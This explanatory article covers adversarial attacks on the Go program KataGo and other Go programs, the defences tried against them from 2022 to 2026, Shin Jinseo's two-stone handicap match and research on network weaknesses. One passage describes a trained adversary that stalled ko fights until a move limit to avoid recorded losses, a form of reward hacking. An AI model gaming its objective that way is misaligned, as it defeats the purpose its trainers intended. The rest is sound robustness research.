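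Gleave and Wu have both since qualified the term "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Gleave says his group has started to use "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

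## Three defences and how they failed, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022 David Wu began training KataGo on positions with rings, and within a year the original cyclic adversary could no longer beat it. Tseng and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the attack, then trained new adversaries that beat the improved networks, usually with a different kind of ring. They also built two defences of their own, one that put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence and one that replaced its type of network, but new adversaries beat both.

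### What would count as robust

A robust program plays well even in the worst case. In the final version of their paper, published in 2025, Tseng and colleagues give this three meanings:

- Human robustness: no opponent can lead the program into a game-losing blunder that a person would avoid.
- Training-compute robustness: it takes a lot of computing to train an opponent that beats the program.
- Inference-compute robustness: the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

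The test for human-robustness involves a hypothetical observer who knows how the game will go and can have an ordinary player choose any of the program's moves. If that player would consistently and deliberately turn losses into wins, the program isn't human-robust. Beginners who spoil an attack by accident, through needless captures, don't count.

Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computing needed to train an opponent that reaches a given win rate against a program, when the opponent uses no more computing per move than the program does. Nobody can find the exact minimum, because that would mean trying every training method. If training an attack used 5% as much computing as training the program, the minimum is at most 5%. Figures near 100% would mean little, since anyone could repeat the program's own training and get an equal opponent, which would win half the games.

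To test the effect of search, the group compared each adversary with a copy of the victim fixed at 512 visits per move. If the victim needs more visits to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, search isn't correcting the weakness very well.

### Training on hand-made positions

Wu's defence starts some of KataGo's self-play games from positions that already contain a ring. KataGo plays both sides from there, so its network trains on games in which the ring dies. Games started this way made up 0.08% of self-play games at first, and their share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring and Wu added them.

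Training produced good results against the original adversary, but only after several hundred million steps. The 2022 network had lost every game to this adversary without search. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the group's website, the May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it without search. The December 2023 network never lost to it when using search.

But the original adversary had stopped training while KataGo continued. Wang and colleagues resumed its training against the May 2023 network, and Tseng and colleagues did so against the later networks. Each time, it found rings that KataGo misjudged.

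| KataGo network | KataGo's visits per move | Retrained adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The last column includes the compute used to train every earlier adversary that the new one built on. It also uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did, which lowers the original adversary's compute from 14% of the 2022 network's to 10%.

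The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attack that beat its predecessor. Wu added them to KataGo's training in February 2024, which cut the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train the May 2024 network. The retrained adversary wins more than half its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searches about a thousand times as much as it needs to for superhuman play.

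The new adversary builds a larger, oblong ring. It also beats the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits in 35% of games, more often than the adversary trained against that network. The earlier adversary nearly always made the same shape inside its ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that Wu's training left fewer shapes that worked.

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand in 2023, also learned the new attacks. The narrower one took him more than 20 attempts against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, he finally disguised it by making his last threat against the ring with a move that was also a valuable capture elsewhere, so it looked ordinary. The larger ring was easier, and he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

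### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also wanted to find attacks that didn't use rings, so they started one adversary from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it learned to use them. They trained it against the December 2023 network, and it learned to make KataGo give away two stones when the superko rule prevents KataGo from taking one back.

Here is a simplified example in the corner of a larger board. X is the adversary and O is KataGo, whose outer stones are safe.

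```
3   O O O O O O
2   X X X X O O
1   . X . O . O
    a b c d e f
```

The black group has one eye, at a1, and is dead. Black can't play e1, because that stone would have no liberties and would capture nothing. If Black plays c1, White can capture the whole group by playing a1. White can safely leave the position alone, or play e1 to remove all doubt.

Suppose White plays c1 instead:

1. The move looks like a threat, because it leaves the black group with a single liberty at a1. But the white stones at c1 and d1 also have only one liberty, e1.
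2. Black plays e1 and captures both stones.
3. White would now like to play d1 and capture the stone at e1. That would restore the position in the diagram exactly, so superko forbids it.
4. White has to play elsewhere. Black plays d1, which makes a second eye at c1, and the group is alive.

The simple ko rule would allow White's recapture, because it bars only a return to the position before Black's last move, and the recapture repeats the position before White's gift. White could also get around superko by first making a threat elsewhere that Black had to answer, since the extra stones would change the board. Even without superko, the gift would gain nothing, because the recapture would return the board to the position before the gift, with Black to move.

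KataGo trained with superko, and its network receives a list of moves that superko currently forbids. But in the example, superko forbids d1 only after Black captures, so d1 isn't yet on the list when White makes the gift.

In one published game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first gave the adversary a chance to capture two stones at move 206, when capturing them would not yet have saved the adversary's group. The adversary then made an eye elsewhere in that group. KataGo allowed the same capture again at move 344, and by move 347 the group was alive. The same thing happened on the left side at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

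The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training that used 6% as much compute as KataGo's. For part of its training, it avoided losing by prolonging ko fights until the game reached a 900-move limit, and at one point 59% of its games ended this way. The researchers began counting these games as losses, then as worse than ordinary losses, and the adversary stopped stalling.

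More search protects KataGo well against the gift attack, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. The group comes back to life a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so a slightly deeper search detects this. An adversary that uses rings can set up its attack further in advance. Pelrine succeeded with the gift attack only against KataGo without search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the adversary won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

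### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method needs somebody to find an attack and choose positions from it. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate this with iterated adversarial training, in which the victim and the adversary take turns learning. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. The victim trains until its results against the latest adversary stop improving. It plays 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength.
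2. The adversary trains against the new victim, starting with a victim that hardly searches and moving on to one that searches more.

The victim therefore met the attack in full games, and far more often than in Wu's training. The group then played every adversary against every victim. The first few rows and columns of the grid follow this pattern. Each cell gives the usual winner when the victim uses 16 visits.

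| | Original adversary | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | adversary | adversary | adversary |
| Victim 1 | victim | adversary | adversary |
| Victim 2 | victim | victim | adversary |

Each victim learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, but the next adversary found a way around that defence. Victims rarely won every game even against the adversaries they had trained against, losing occasionally with 256 visits and often with four. Some later adversaries did badly against the very victims they were trained to beat, but the group had stopped training several of them early to save computing power. The ninth adversary beat all the victims, so the earlier ones probably failed because their attacks were weak rather than because the defences were strong.

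All nine adversaries used rings, but the group inside the ring varied. It was very large in round two and small in rounds four to six. It included kos in rounds seven and eight, and in the last round it was a diamond of four stones. A person who knows how to defend against one variation could almost certainly defend against them all, but the victims had to learn each one separately.

The final victim faced the ninth adversary and two others that had never played any of the earlier victims.

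| Adversary | Starting point | Share of victim's compute | Win rate by victim's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | Eighth adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| "Atari" | Early version without rings | under 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| "Stalling" | Original cyclic adversary | 9% | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |

The atari adversary is the fairest test of what an outsider could do, because its training used nothing from the nine rounds. Its attack still used a ring, but this one was held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner connects the stones by playing on the other, so players normally consider the shape very strong.

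The adversary surrounds the ring, leaving many of its own stones in atari. In a game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, it then began threatening to split the joints at move 217. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, using up liberties each time. At move 222 it filled one liberty too many, and the adversary captured the entire ring. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari instead.

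The stalling adversary passes on its first few turns, and in one game it didn't place a stone until move 9. When the victim is White, it could pass in reply and win immediately on komi, but a default setting in KataGo prevents this. Turning the setting off defeats this adversary, though the group expects training without it would have produced another attack. Nobody knows for certain why the passes help.

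These adversaries used 600 visits per move against victims with 512, so they might have won because they searched more. To check, the group reduced the search of the atari, stalling and gift adversaries. With 64 visits per move, they still won between 55% and 91% of their games, and without any search they won between 13% and 29%.

The nine rounds also made the victim somewhat weaker at ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits, so it was about 107 rating points weaker but still well above any human. The attack on it also worked against other networks. The ninth adversary won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network.

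### A transformer instead of convolutions

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF all used convolutional networks. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails on large groups. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) explains that a vision transformer seemed promising because it divides the board into small patches and can combine distant ones directly, so it might be able to take in a large ring.

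Nobody had trained a strong transformer-based Go program through self-play before. The group started with a network of four layers, then moved to eight and finally sixteen, training each larger network on the smaller one's games before it played its own. They estimated that this took 563 GPU-days, not counting the extra compute used because of an inefficient setting they discovered later. The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network they trained for comparison.

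The transformer needed a great deal of search to play at the top level. Its estimated rating was 3863 at 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest human rating ever, 3877, and 3974 at 65,536 visits. The program played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and rose to ninth place, but few top professionals play there, so the group paid two professionals for games. It beat Yilun Yang and split two games with Ryan Li. According to *Vision transformer*, Li won the first with a notoriously complicated corner opening and agreed to avoid it in the second. The transformer hadn't trained on the opening positions that fixed the same weakness in KataGo.

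The original cyclic adversary, without retraining, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolutions therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Pelrine found the transformer the easiest of the defended programs to beat by hand, and beat it at 65,536 visits.

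The group also built a position on an 11×11 board to check that the ring itself was the problem. Black was winning, but the transformer with 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced that to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly too.

A mixed design has done better, but in a much easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compares a ten-block convolutional network with one in which some blocks are transformers. Both learned from a million human games. They then played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, from positions where a ring had already formed. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the mixed one lost 24%. But the adversary was not retrained against either network. Wu's defence had also reduced this adversary's wins to zero,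 and later adversaries still beat it.

### What the defences achieved

Defending would be easy if attackers never changed their methods, because learning to stop a known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. One victim learned its defence in eight GPU-days, while no adversary took fewer than 238.

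A defence has to cover attacks nobody has found yet, while an attacker needs only one that works. The defender also had to train both sides in each round, because the victim couldn't learn without a new adversary to play. The group stopped after nine rounds because it ran out of computing, so it's unknown whether more rounds would have been enough.

The defences did make attacks harder. The original adversary beat the undefended KataGo in 72% of games at ten million visits, and none of the new adversaries has done as well against a defended network. The atari adversary began from the same early version as the original adversary and learned sooner to beat its victim at 256 visits. But after 1,401 GPU-days it had stopped improving, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

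That plateau may not be permanent, because the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary's results show that the final victim has weaknesses at 65,536 visits, though the atari adversary didn't find them.

None of the defended programs meets the standard of human robustness. An amateur could avoid almost all of the losses by capturing the stones inside a ring before the ring itself dies, not offering the two stones, or not filling the ring's last liberty. Search largely stops the gift and atari attacks, but the programs need more of it to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a 512-visit copy of themselves.

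The evidence on training compute is strongest for the KataGo networks, where successful adversaries used between 5% and 26% as much as the victim. Each still took a lot of computing, 1,400 to 7,300 GPU-days including the training it inherited. For the transformer, the percentage is not very informative because it depends on which training is counted. Its adversary used 4.7 times as much compute as the victim if the original adversary's training is included, and 73% as much if only the retraining is.

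Ring positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's games, and Wu cared mainly about ordinary strength, so Wu's defence was arguably never a full-scale attempt. A larger share might have worked better, but the nine rounds used a much larger share and still failed. This suggests that more examples of known attacks won't be enough unless the network learns something more general from them.

### Remedies that remain untested

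Tseng and colleagues see two ways to improve adversarial training. One is to find attacks with less computation, so that a victim can train against many more of them. Latent adversarial training, for example, disturbs the numbers inside a network directly, without having to find a complete sequence of moves that causes the same error. The other, for which they don't have a method, is to make the victim learn more from each attack, so that it can generalize from a few rings to all of them.

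They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play. In PSRO, a program builds a collection of strategies by repeatedly training a new one against a mixture of the old ones. DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego, was trained to approach a Nash equilibrium rather than to beat its current self. With either method, a program might discover rings during training and learn to handle them, but the group didn't test these methods on Go.

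A last possible defence is to let the program keep learning while somebody is attacking it, so that it might adapt before the attack is ready. This would help an online service more than a program that anyone can download, because an attacker can keep an old copy of a downloaded program.

### KataGo since May 2024

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked has 18 blocks and dates from May 2024. KataGo's first 28-block network appeared that month, but they left it out because supporting it would have required changes to their software. By the end of that year, the strongest public networks were ones they hadn't attacked.

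KataGo has since also changed its type of network, to transformers. On 25 August 2026 the project announced on its training site that the first transformers were available to volunteers and that self-play would switch to them shortly. On 15 September it reported that training was fast and healthy, but that problems in the process were probably keeping the transformers weaker than they should be. By mid-November a transformer was the project's strongest reliably rated network, and volunteers had contributed more than 106 million training games since 2020.

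The site's updates for 2025 and 2026 don't mention cyclic attacks. As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on any KataGo network from those two years, or a test of one against a retrained adversary. The new transformers are much stronger than the one that lost 78% of its games, so that result doesn't directly apply to them. Testing them would require training another adversary against them, as the group did with the networks of 2023 and 2024.

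## How far the programs are from perfect play and from the best people, to 2026

Nobody can directly measure how far a program is from perfect play on a full board, so the evidence is partial. KataGo's networks have kept gaining rating points, but ratings only compare players with each other. Handicap games measure the gap between two players in stones and points. Proofs give certain answers, but only for small boards and local problems.

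### Ratings and handicap stones

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's 2022 network, at 512 visits per move, was 655 Elo points stronger than the top human player. By the Elo formula, that player should win about one even game in 44. Nobody has played the hundreds of even games it would take to check this. Ratings also can't show how close a program is to perfect play, because there is no perfect player to rate it against.

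A handicap measures the gap in points. If moving first is worth about seven points, an early move is worth about fourteen, because a player who passes goes from seven points ahead to seven behind. A two-stone handicap is like Black moving first, White passing, and Black moving again, so Black leads by roughly 7 + 14 = 21 points. Each further stone adds about fourteen.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, had KataGo play against itself, with 1,000 visits per move on one side and two on the other. The 1,000-visit version won by an average of 57.8 points, which corresponds to between four and five handicap stones. A perfect player would beat the two-visit version by at least that much on average.

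A handicap game, however, partly tests how well the weaker player protects a lead, which an even game might hardly test. The player with the extra stones starts ahead and can win even while losing ground, as long as the lead lasts to the end. Keeping the position simple helps, so the stronger player has to complicate it.

### Two stones in Seoul

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the South Korean professional ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He took Black with two handicap stones in each.

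| Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Shin had five hours per game, then a single 30-second period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report that draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper report, adds that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Even so, 20 seconds on that hardware should allow thousands of visits per move, far more than the 64 to 128 at which KataGo becomes superhuman. Neither report names the network, but KataGo's first official version with transformer support came out eight days after the match, so Shin probably faced a convolutional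 one.

The two reports give Shin's starting lead as 18.5 points and about 17 points, a little below the rule of thumb. His estimated chance of winning was 99%. A program's estimate comes from games between equal players, so it describes how KataGo would do with Shin's stones, rather than how Shin would do against KataGo. KataGo's opening in the first game surprised him. His estimated chance began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead.

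For the second game Shin chose a long, well-studied corner sequence named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. It lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. 정 (2026) writes in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* that Shin had prepared his strategy for more than a month.

By move 160 Shin's lead was down to six points, but with so little of the game left, his estimated chance of winning was still 99%. He then cut off some white stones in the centre, which raised his lead to eight points but lowered his chance to 98%, because the outcome of the fight that followed was uncertain. KataGo counterattacked, and the estimate fell as low as 89% before Shin found the right sequence. He said afterwards that for a while he had thought he was losing.

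Shin had said before the third game that he meant to avoid fighting and hold on to safe territory. He came closer to his plan this time. There was no large middle-game fight, and both sides mostly took territory. From move 80 Shin attacked along the upper side, built a large framework towards the centre and turned it into points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

The reasons for this plan are psychological as well as technical. 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) explains that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent tends to assume that the program has already worked out the answer.

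### How much the match measures

Shin started each game 18.5 points ahead. KataGo overcame the whole lead and finished ahead in the first game, then gained about 14 points in the second and 7 in the third. These gains don't predict the margin in even games, because Shin gave up some points on purpose for safety, and a program that is far behind may try moves it would otherwise reject.

Three games are also very few. Even if they were independent, two wins out of three would be compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The games weren't independent, because Shin changed his approach after losing the first.

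Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a review by an online Go school, describes the stones and the extra time as meant to give both sides roughly equal chances. But Yonhap, as relayed by 观察者网, reported that most people in the Go world expected Shin to lose and would have counted one win as a success. Earlier results supported that expectation. The Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo described KataGo's record against professionals who received two stones as overwhelming, and IT之家 calls Shin the first professional to beat it in an official game at that handicap. His result is therefore better than his colleagues' had been, but it is hard to tell by how much without knowing the number of earlier games and their time limits.

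Between 2013 and 2015 the best programs needed a handicap of about four stones to have an even chance against professionals. Now the best professional takes a two-stone handicap against a program, a shift of about six stones in eleven years. Shin told reporters that he would like to try again on less favourable terms, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). The next smaller handicap would be to play Black without komi, which is worth about seven points.

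Headlines about the match often left out the handicap, including 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 '인간승리'…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), which has "human victory" in its title, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. The PC Gamer article also opens by wrongly calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine had beaten it without a handicap in 2023 with the cyclic attack.

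Shin instead won by choosing a suitable opening, defending accurately and counting the endgame well. The accounts of the games describe no ring or other trick.

### Checking against proofs

Showing that a particular judgement is correct takes a proof, which ratings and handicaps don't provide. On the full board, proofs are practical in only a few cases, including life-and-death problems, where one player tries to save certain stones and the other tries to capture them all. A move far away might matter, as with ladders, so a naive program must either search the whole board or rely on a person to mark the relevant area.

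A relevance zone removes that choice. It is a set of points where the arrangement of stones guarantees that the defender wins, whatever is on the rest of the board. Here White moves first and Black wants to live.

```
3   O O O O O O .
2   X X X X X O .
1   . . . . X O .
    a b c d e f g
```

Suppose White plays far away. Black plays b1, which makes one eye at a1 and another at c1 and d1, and the group is safe. This line depends only on ten points, the six black stones and the four empty points beside them, which form its relevance zone. Black could give the same answer to any other White move outside the zone. If the rest of a 19×19 board is empty, this line covers 343 of White's 347 possible moves. The program still has to check a1, b1, c1 and d1. Black answers a1 or c1 with b1, and b1 or d1 with c1, and lives each time. The proof then holds for every position in which those ten points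 are the same.

Shih and colleagues took 106 problems from a dictionary of life and death by the professional Cho Chikun and used them to test programs that find these zones during the search. An older method, in which a person marked the search area, had solved 11 of them. Searching with relevance zones solved 68 within five minutes each. Storing the proved patterns and reusing them wherever the same stones appeared raised this to 83. The method might solve the other 23 with more time.

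A strong amateur on the team chose seven of the solved problems for closer study. In two, the program found an answer that the book doesn't accept. One answer saves the group but leaves it with less territory, which Cho counts as a failure. The other is valid, but the book gives only one correct first move for that problem.

The program used a small AlphaZero-style network to decide where to search, and the network was badly wrong on some rare shapes. The clearest cases involve *ishinoshita*, or "under the stones", in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays in the emptied space to capture stones in return. In one such problem, the network gave White a value of 0.99, close to a certain win, in a position that Black wins. In a similar problem that White wins, it gave Black 0.99, and the search eventually brought the value down to −0.95.

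These errors couldn't make the final answers wrong, because the search counts a group as alive only when it is pass-alive, but they could waste a lot of time. In one problem, the network rated a slower winning move higher than a faster one, and the search spent about 300,000 visits on the slower move. The version that reused patterns solved the whole problem in 12,566 positions instead of 373,086.

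Shih and colleagues suggest that the network had seen too few of these shapes in training. It had only five blocks and learned from 2,946 life-and-death problems, so its mistakes aren't evidence of how often KataGo would misjudge the same positions.

No comparable proof exists for the most famous hard problem in Go, which comes from *Igo Hatsuyoron*, an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. David Wu tried to settle it with a neural network in his 2019 article *Deep-Learning the Hardest Go Problem in the World*. Shih and colleagues report that attempts with AlphaZero-style programs have not produced a definitive result. The problem covers the whole board, so a relevance zone might have to include most of the board and would then save little work. A program can estimate who wins and suggest a line of play, but someone who disagrees can always propose a reply that the program hasn't refuted.

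### How professionals play since 2016

Top players now routinely study with programs, and several research groups have looked for the effects in game records. Cerioli and colleagues summarize earlier findings that exposure to AI in board games is associated with better moves and more new ones, but also with convergence on fewer patterns. Players can make more new moves and still converge if they replace their old habits with the same new ones. Professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then settled down.

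Their own study, from October 2026, measures how strongly the different parts of the board depend on one another, which they call strategic tension. For each position, the calculation runs as follows:

1. KataGo predicts who will own each point. The computer lists the groups of stones and the contested zones, which are areas of empty points whose owner is uncertain.
2. It adds a stone for the player to move at a random empty point and records how the predicted ownership near each group or zone changes. It repeats this many times.
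3. It links a group to another group, or to a zone, with strength

w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δᵢ Δⱼ| × √(Eᵢ Eⱼ) / 19.

Here d is the distance between the two groups, L is a length that shrinks as the board fills, Δ is the change in predicted ownership, and E adjusts for liberties and size. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which grows when many groups depend on one another at once. For four groups with links of 0.1, the tension is 0.1 if they form two separate pairs and 0.3 if each group is linked to all the others.

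Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games from each four-year period. The total was fairly steady until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its earlier level. Since 2016 the professionals' total has been close to, but slightly below, that of Leela Zero at 200 visits per move.

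The peak fits AlphaGo's influence well, but the start of the rise does not. According to the study, the first Monte Carlo programs, such as Crazy Stone, appeared at about that time. But they were far weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them. Some other change in the professional game may have begun the trend, and AI may then have strengthened it.

Higher tension isn't in itself a sign of greater skill. Beginners at 18 kyu produce more tension than random play because they fight at close quarters and leave many weak groups, and tension falls steadily as amateurs improve. Professionals also haven't simply copied where programs put their stones. They play slightly closer to the previous move than players did before 2016, and more often in contact with enemy stones. The change is in how many unsettled areas they are willing to leave on the board at once.

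They still handle such positions less well than programs do. In games that are still close, people make more errors through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the programs Cerioli and colleagues examined seem to keep making few. Shin's cut at move 160 of his second game fit that pattern, since it gained two points but nearly lost him the lead.

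## Why a small network can judge Go, and why it leaves gaps

The KataGo network that the cyclic attack beat in 2022 has about 47 million weights. Its 40 blocks contain two layers each, and every layer connects 256 input channels to 256 output channels, with one weight per pair at each point of a 3×3 square. That makes 256 × 256 × 9, or 589,824, weights per layer and 47.2 million across all 80 layers. The same calculation for six blocks gives 7.08 million, close to the 7.146 million that *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports for a six-block network of this width. At 32 bits per weight, KataGo's network takes up 1.5 billion bits, or 190 megabytes.

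Wang and colleagues give the network's full name, which includes its number of training positions, 2.9 billion. Go has 2.08 × 10^170 legal positions, so the network had one training position for every 7 × 10^160 of them and has one bit for every 1.4 × 10^161. More training hardly changes these figures. By November 2026, KataGo's volunteers had produced 5.4 billion training positions, or one for every 4 × 10^160 legal positions.

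A stronger network doesn't have to be larger, either. In January 2023 the KataGo project introduced an 18-block design and described it as about as strong as its 60-block networks, which have about 111 million weights by the same calculation. *Recent Releases of katagomo*, by hzyhhzy, gives a figure of 22 million weights for a network of the 18-block design trained to play a different board game.

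KataGo's success depends on regularities in Go. None of these networks can be a compressed table of positions. The 2022 network has half a bit of storage for each position it trained on, while recording one move out of 250 takes about eight bits. If Go had no regularities and a coin toss had decided who wins each legal position, there would be 2^(2.08 × 10^170) possible sets of results but at most 2^(1.5 × 10^9) different networks. For nearly every set of results, even the best network would be right only about half the time.

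### Nearly right moves and nearly right keys

Most legal positions never come up in play, so a program loses nothing by misjudging them. In the positions that do come up, a small change usually has a small effect. For example, moving a stone within safe territory rarely changes who is winning, and a corner shape that lives in one game usually lives in another.

Convolutional networks use this by applying the same 3×3 weights at all 361 points, so they can recognise a shape learned in one corner in the others. A single layer with a separate weight linking every number on the board to every other would need (361 × 256)², or 8.5 billion, weights, which is 180 times as many as KataGo's whole network has.

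The number of possible answers matters much less than whether a nearly correct one is useful. In Go, a network that judges positions slightly better wins slightly more games, so training can improve it in small steps. Guessing a cipher key doesn't allow this kind of gradual improvement. A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far fewer than the number of positions in Go, but if the cipher is well designed, decrypting a message with any wrong key produces apparent noise, even if 127 of the 128 bits are correct. Someone who has tried a billion wrong keys has learned only that those billion are wrong, and must expect to try about half of the rest.

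Some Go positions are more like ciphers. Lichtenstein and Sipser built corridors out of logical formulas, where changing one junction can reverse the result and the overall shape doesn't show who wins. Such positions don't arise in sensible play, but ladders are a milder and far more common case.

### Two boards that differ by one stone

With rings, the true result stays the same but the network's estimate changes. In the simplified example below, the outer white stones are safe and # marks a stone that may be either colour.

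```
9   O O O O O O O
8   O X X X X X O
7   O X O O . X O
6   O X O . O X O
5   O # O O O X O
4   O X O . O X O
3   O X . O O X O
2   O X X X X X O
1   O O O O O O O
    a b c d e f g
```

The black stones form a closed ring if the stone at b5 is black and an open one if it is white. In both cases the black group has two liberties, c3 and e7, and can neither escape nor capture the living white stones inside it, so White owns the whole area.

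Wang and colleagues compared pairs of full boards like this, one pair built by hand and another taken from a game that one of them had played against KataGo. In each pair, recolouring one or two stones opened or closed the ring but changed the score by at most a point and left the best moves the same. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two boards very differently.

The group then compared the 2022 network's intermediate values on the two boards. At layer 25 the values were still similar. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board, most clearly the two labelled M4 and K15. The same channels stood out when the group kept the board fixed and compared the network with a later one that had trained on rings. They stood out more faintly for a ring that was alive. As a control, the group changed a stone on a board where the ring was already broken, and M4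 and K15 showed nothing unusual.

This ties the channels to rings but doesn't establish that the channels cause the mistake. The older and newer networks already diverge at around layers 21 and 22, so M4 and K15 may only pass on an error from an earlier layer, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. One test would be to run the network on the closed ring while replacing the values in those channels with the ones from the open ring. If the estimate became correct, the error would have to pass through those channels. Wang and colleagues suggest layer 26 as a promising place for such interventions.

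Judging these boards takes very little computation. To count a group's liberties, a program can start at one stone, mark it, count any adjacent empty points it hasn't already counted, and repeat for each unmarked neighbour of the same colour. On the board above, that takes 20 steps. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain the defence to novices. The programs' weakness is therefore not due to the positions being intrinsically hard, like Lichtenstein and Sipser's, for which there may be no quick method.

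### A count that goes round in circles

David Wu set out his theory of a faulty local rule in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Because each convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring points, a natural way to count liberties is for each stone to pass along a running total. If a stone has one liberty of its own and the stones to its east have three between them, it passes four to the west. Totals from the west go east in the same way.

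This works on any group shaped like a tree, whose branches never rejoin, because each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route. On a ring, the total returns to its starting point and the network counts the same liberties again. Suppose the total grows by two liberties on each lap of the 20-stone ring above. The network's 80 layers are enough for four laps, so a group with two liberties could appear to have eight, which would normally make it safe in a race to capture.

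Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, needn't cause trouble, because they fit within the reach of a few layers and occur in practically every game. A rule for large rings would take up more of the network and would hardly ever be needed.

Wu's main evidence is that opening a ring usually corrects the evaluation, even when the opposing group inside stays surrounded. It also makes no difference whether the ring's liberties are outside it or shared with the group inside. The essay's author had doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports the theory, since the failures appear only when there is a large ring.

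He was over 70% confident, but only in the broad idea that a convolutional network combined with scarce data produces the error. Nobody has found the running total inside the network. A total that kept growing could explain why M4 and K15 change across the whole board, but so could other faults. The activations also show that some part of the 2022 network responds to cyclic shapes, though perhaps only as a by-product of the error. This complicates the claim by Tseng and colleagues that Go programs fail to represent such shapes.

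### Which explanations survive

Convolutions can't be the only cause, since a retrained adversary also beat the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built. That result doesn't fully rule out Wu's idea, because a transformer doesn't have to combine distant points. It might still learn a local count if that gave the right answer in nearly all its training games.

The type of network seems to affect how large the error is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* measured how well two networks predicted the owner of the stones in 24 games with rings. Ownership runs from −1 to +1, so a network that predicted 0 everywhere would have a mean squared error of 1. The convolutional network had an error of 2.58, which means its predictions were confidently wrong. Adding transformer blocks reduced the error to 1.07, about the same as predicting 0 everywhere. It also raised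 the share of ladders predicted correctly from 59% to 80%.

Self-play is the other main suspected cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that plays only against copies of itself may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. But both of those networks learned from human games, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games against the cyclic adversary, so the weakness can arise without self-play. The networks were small and their games started with the ring already on the board, so these results can't show how much self-play contributes to KataGo's weakness.

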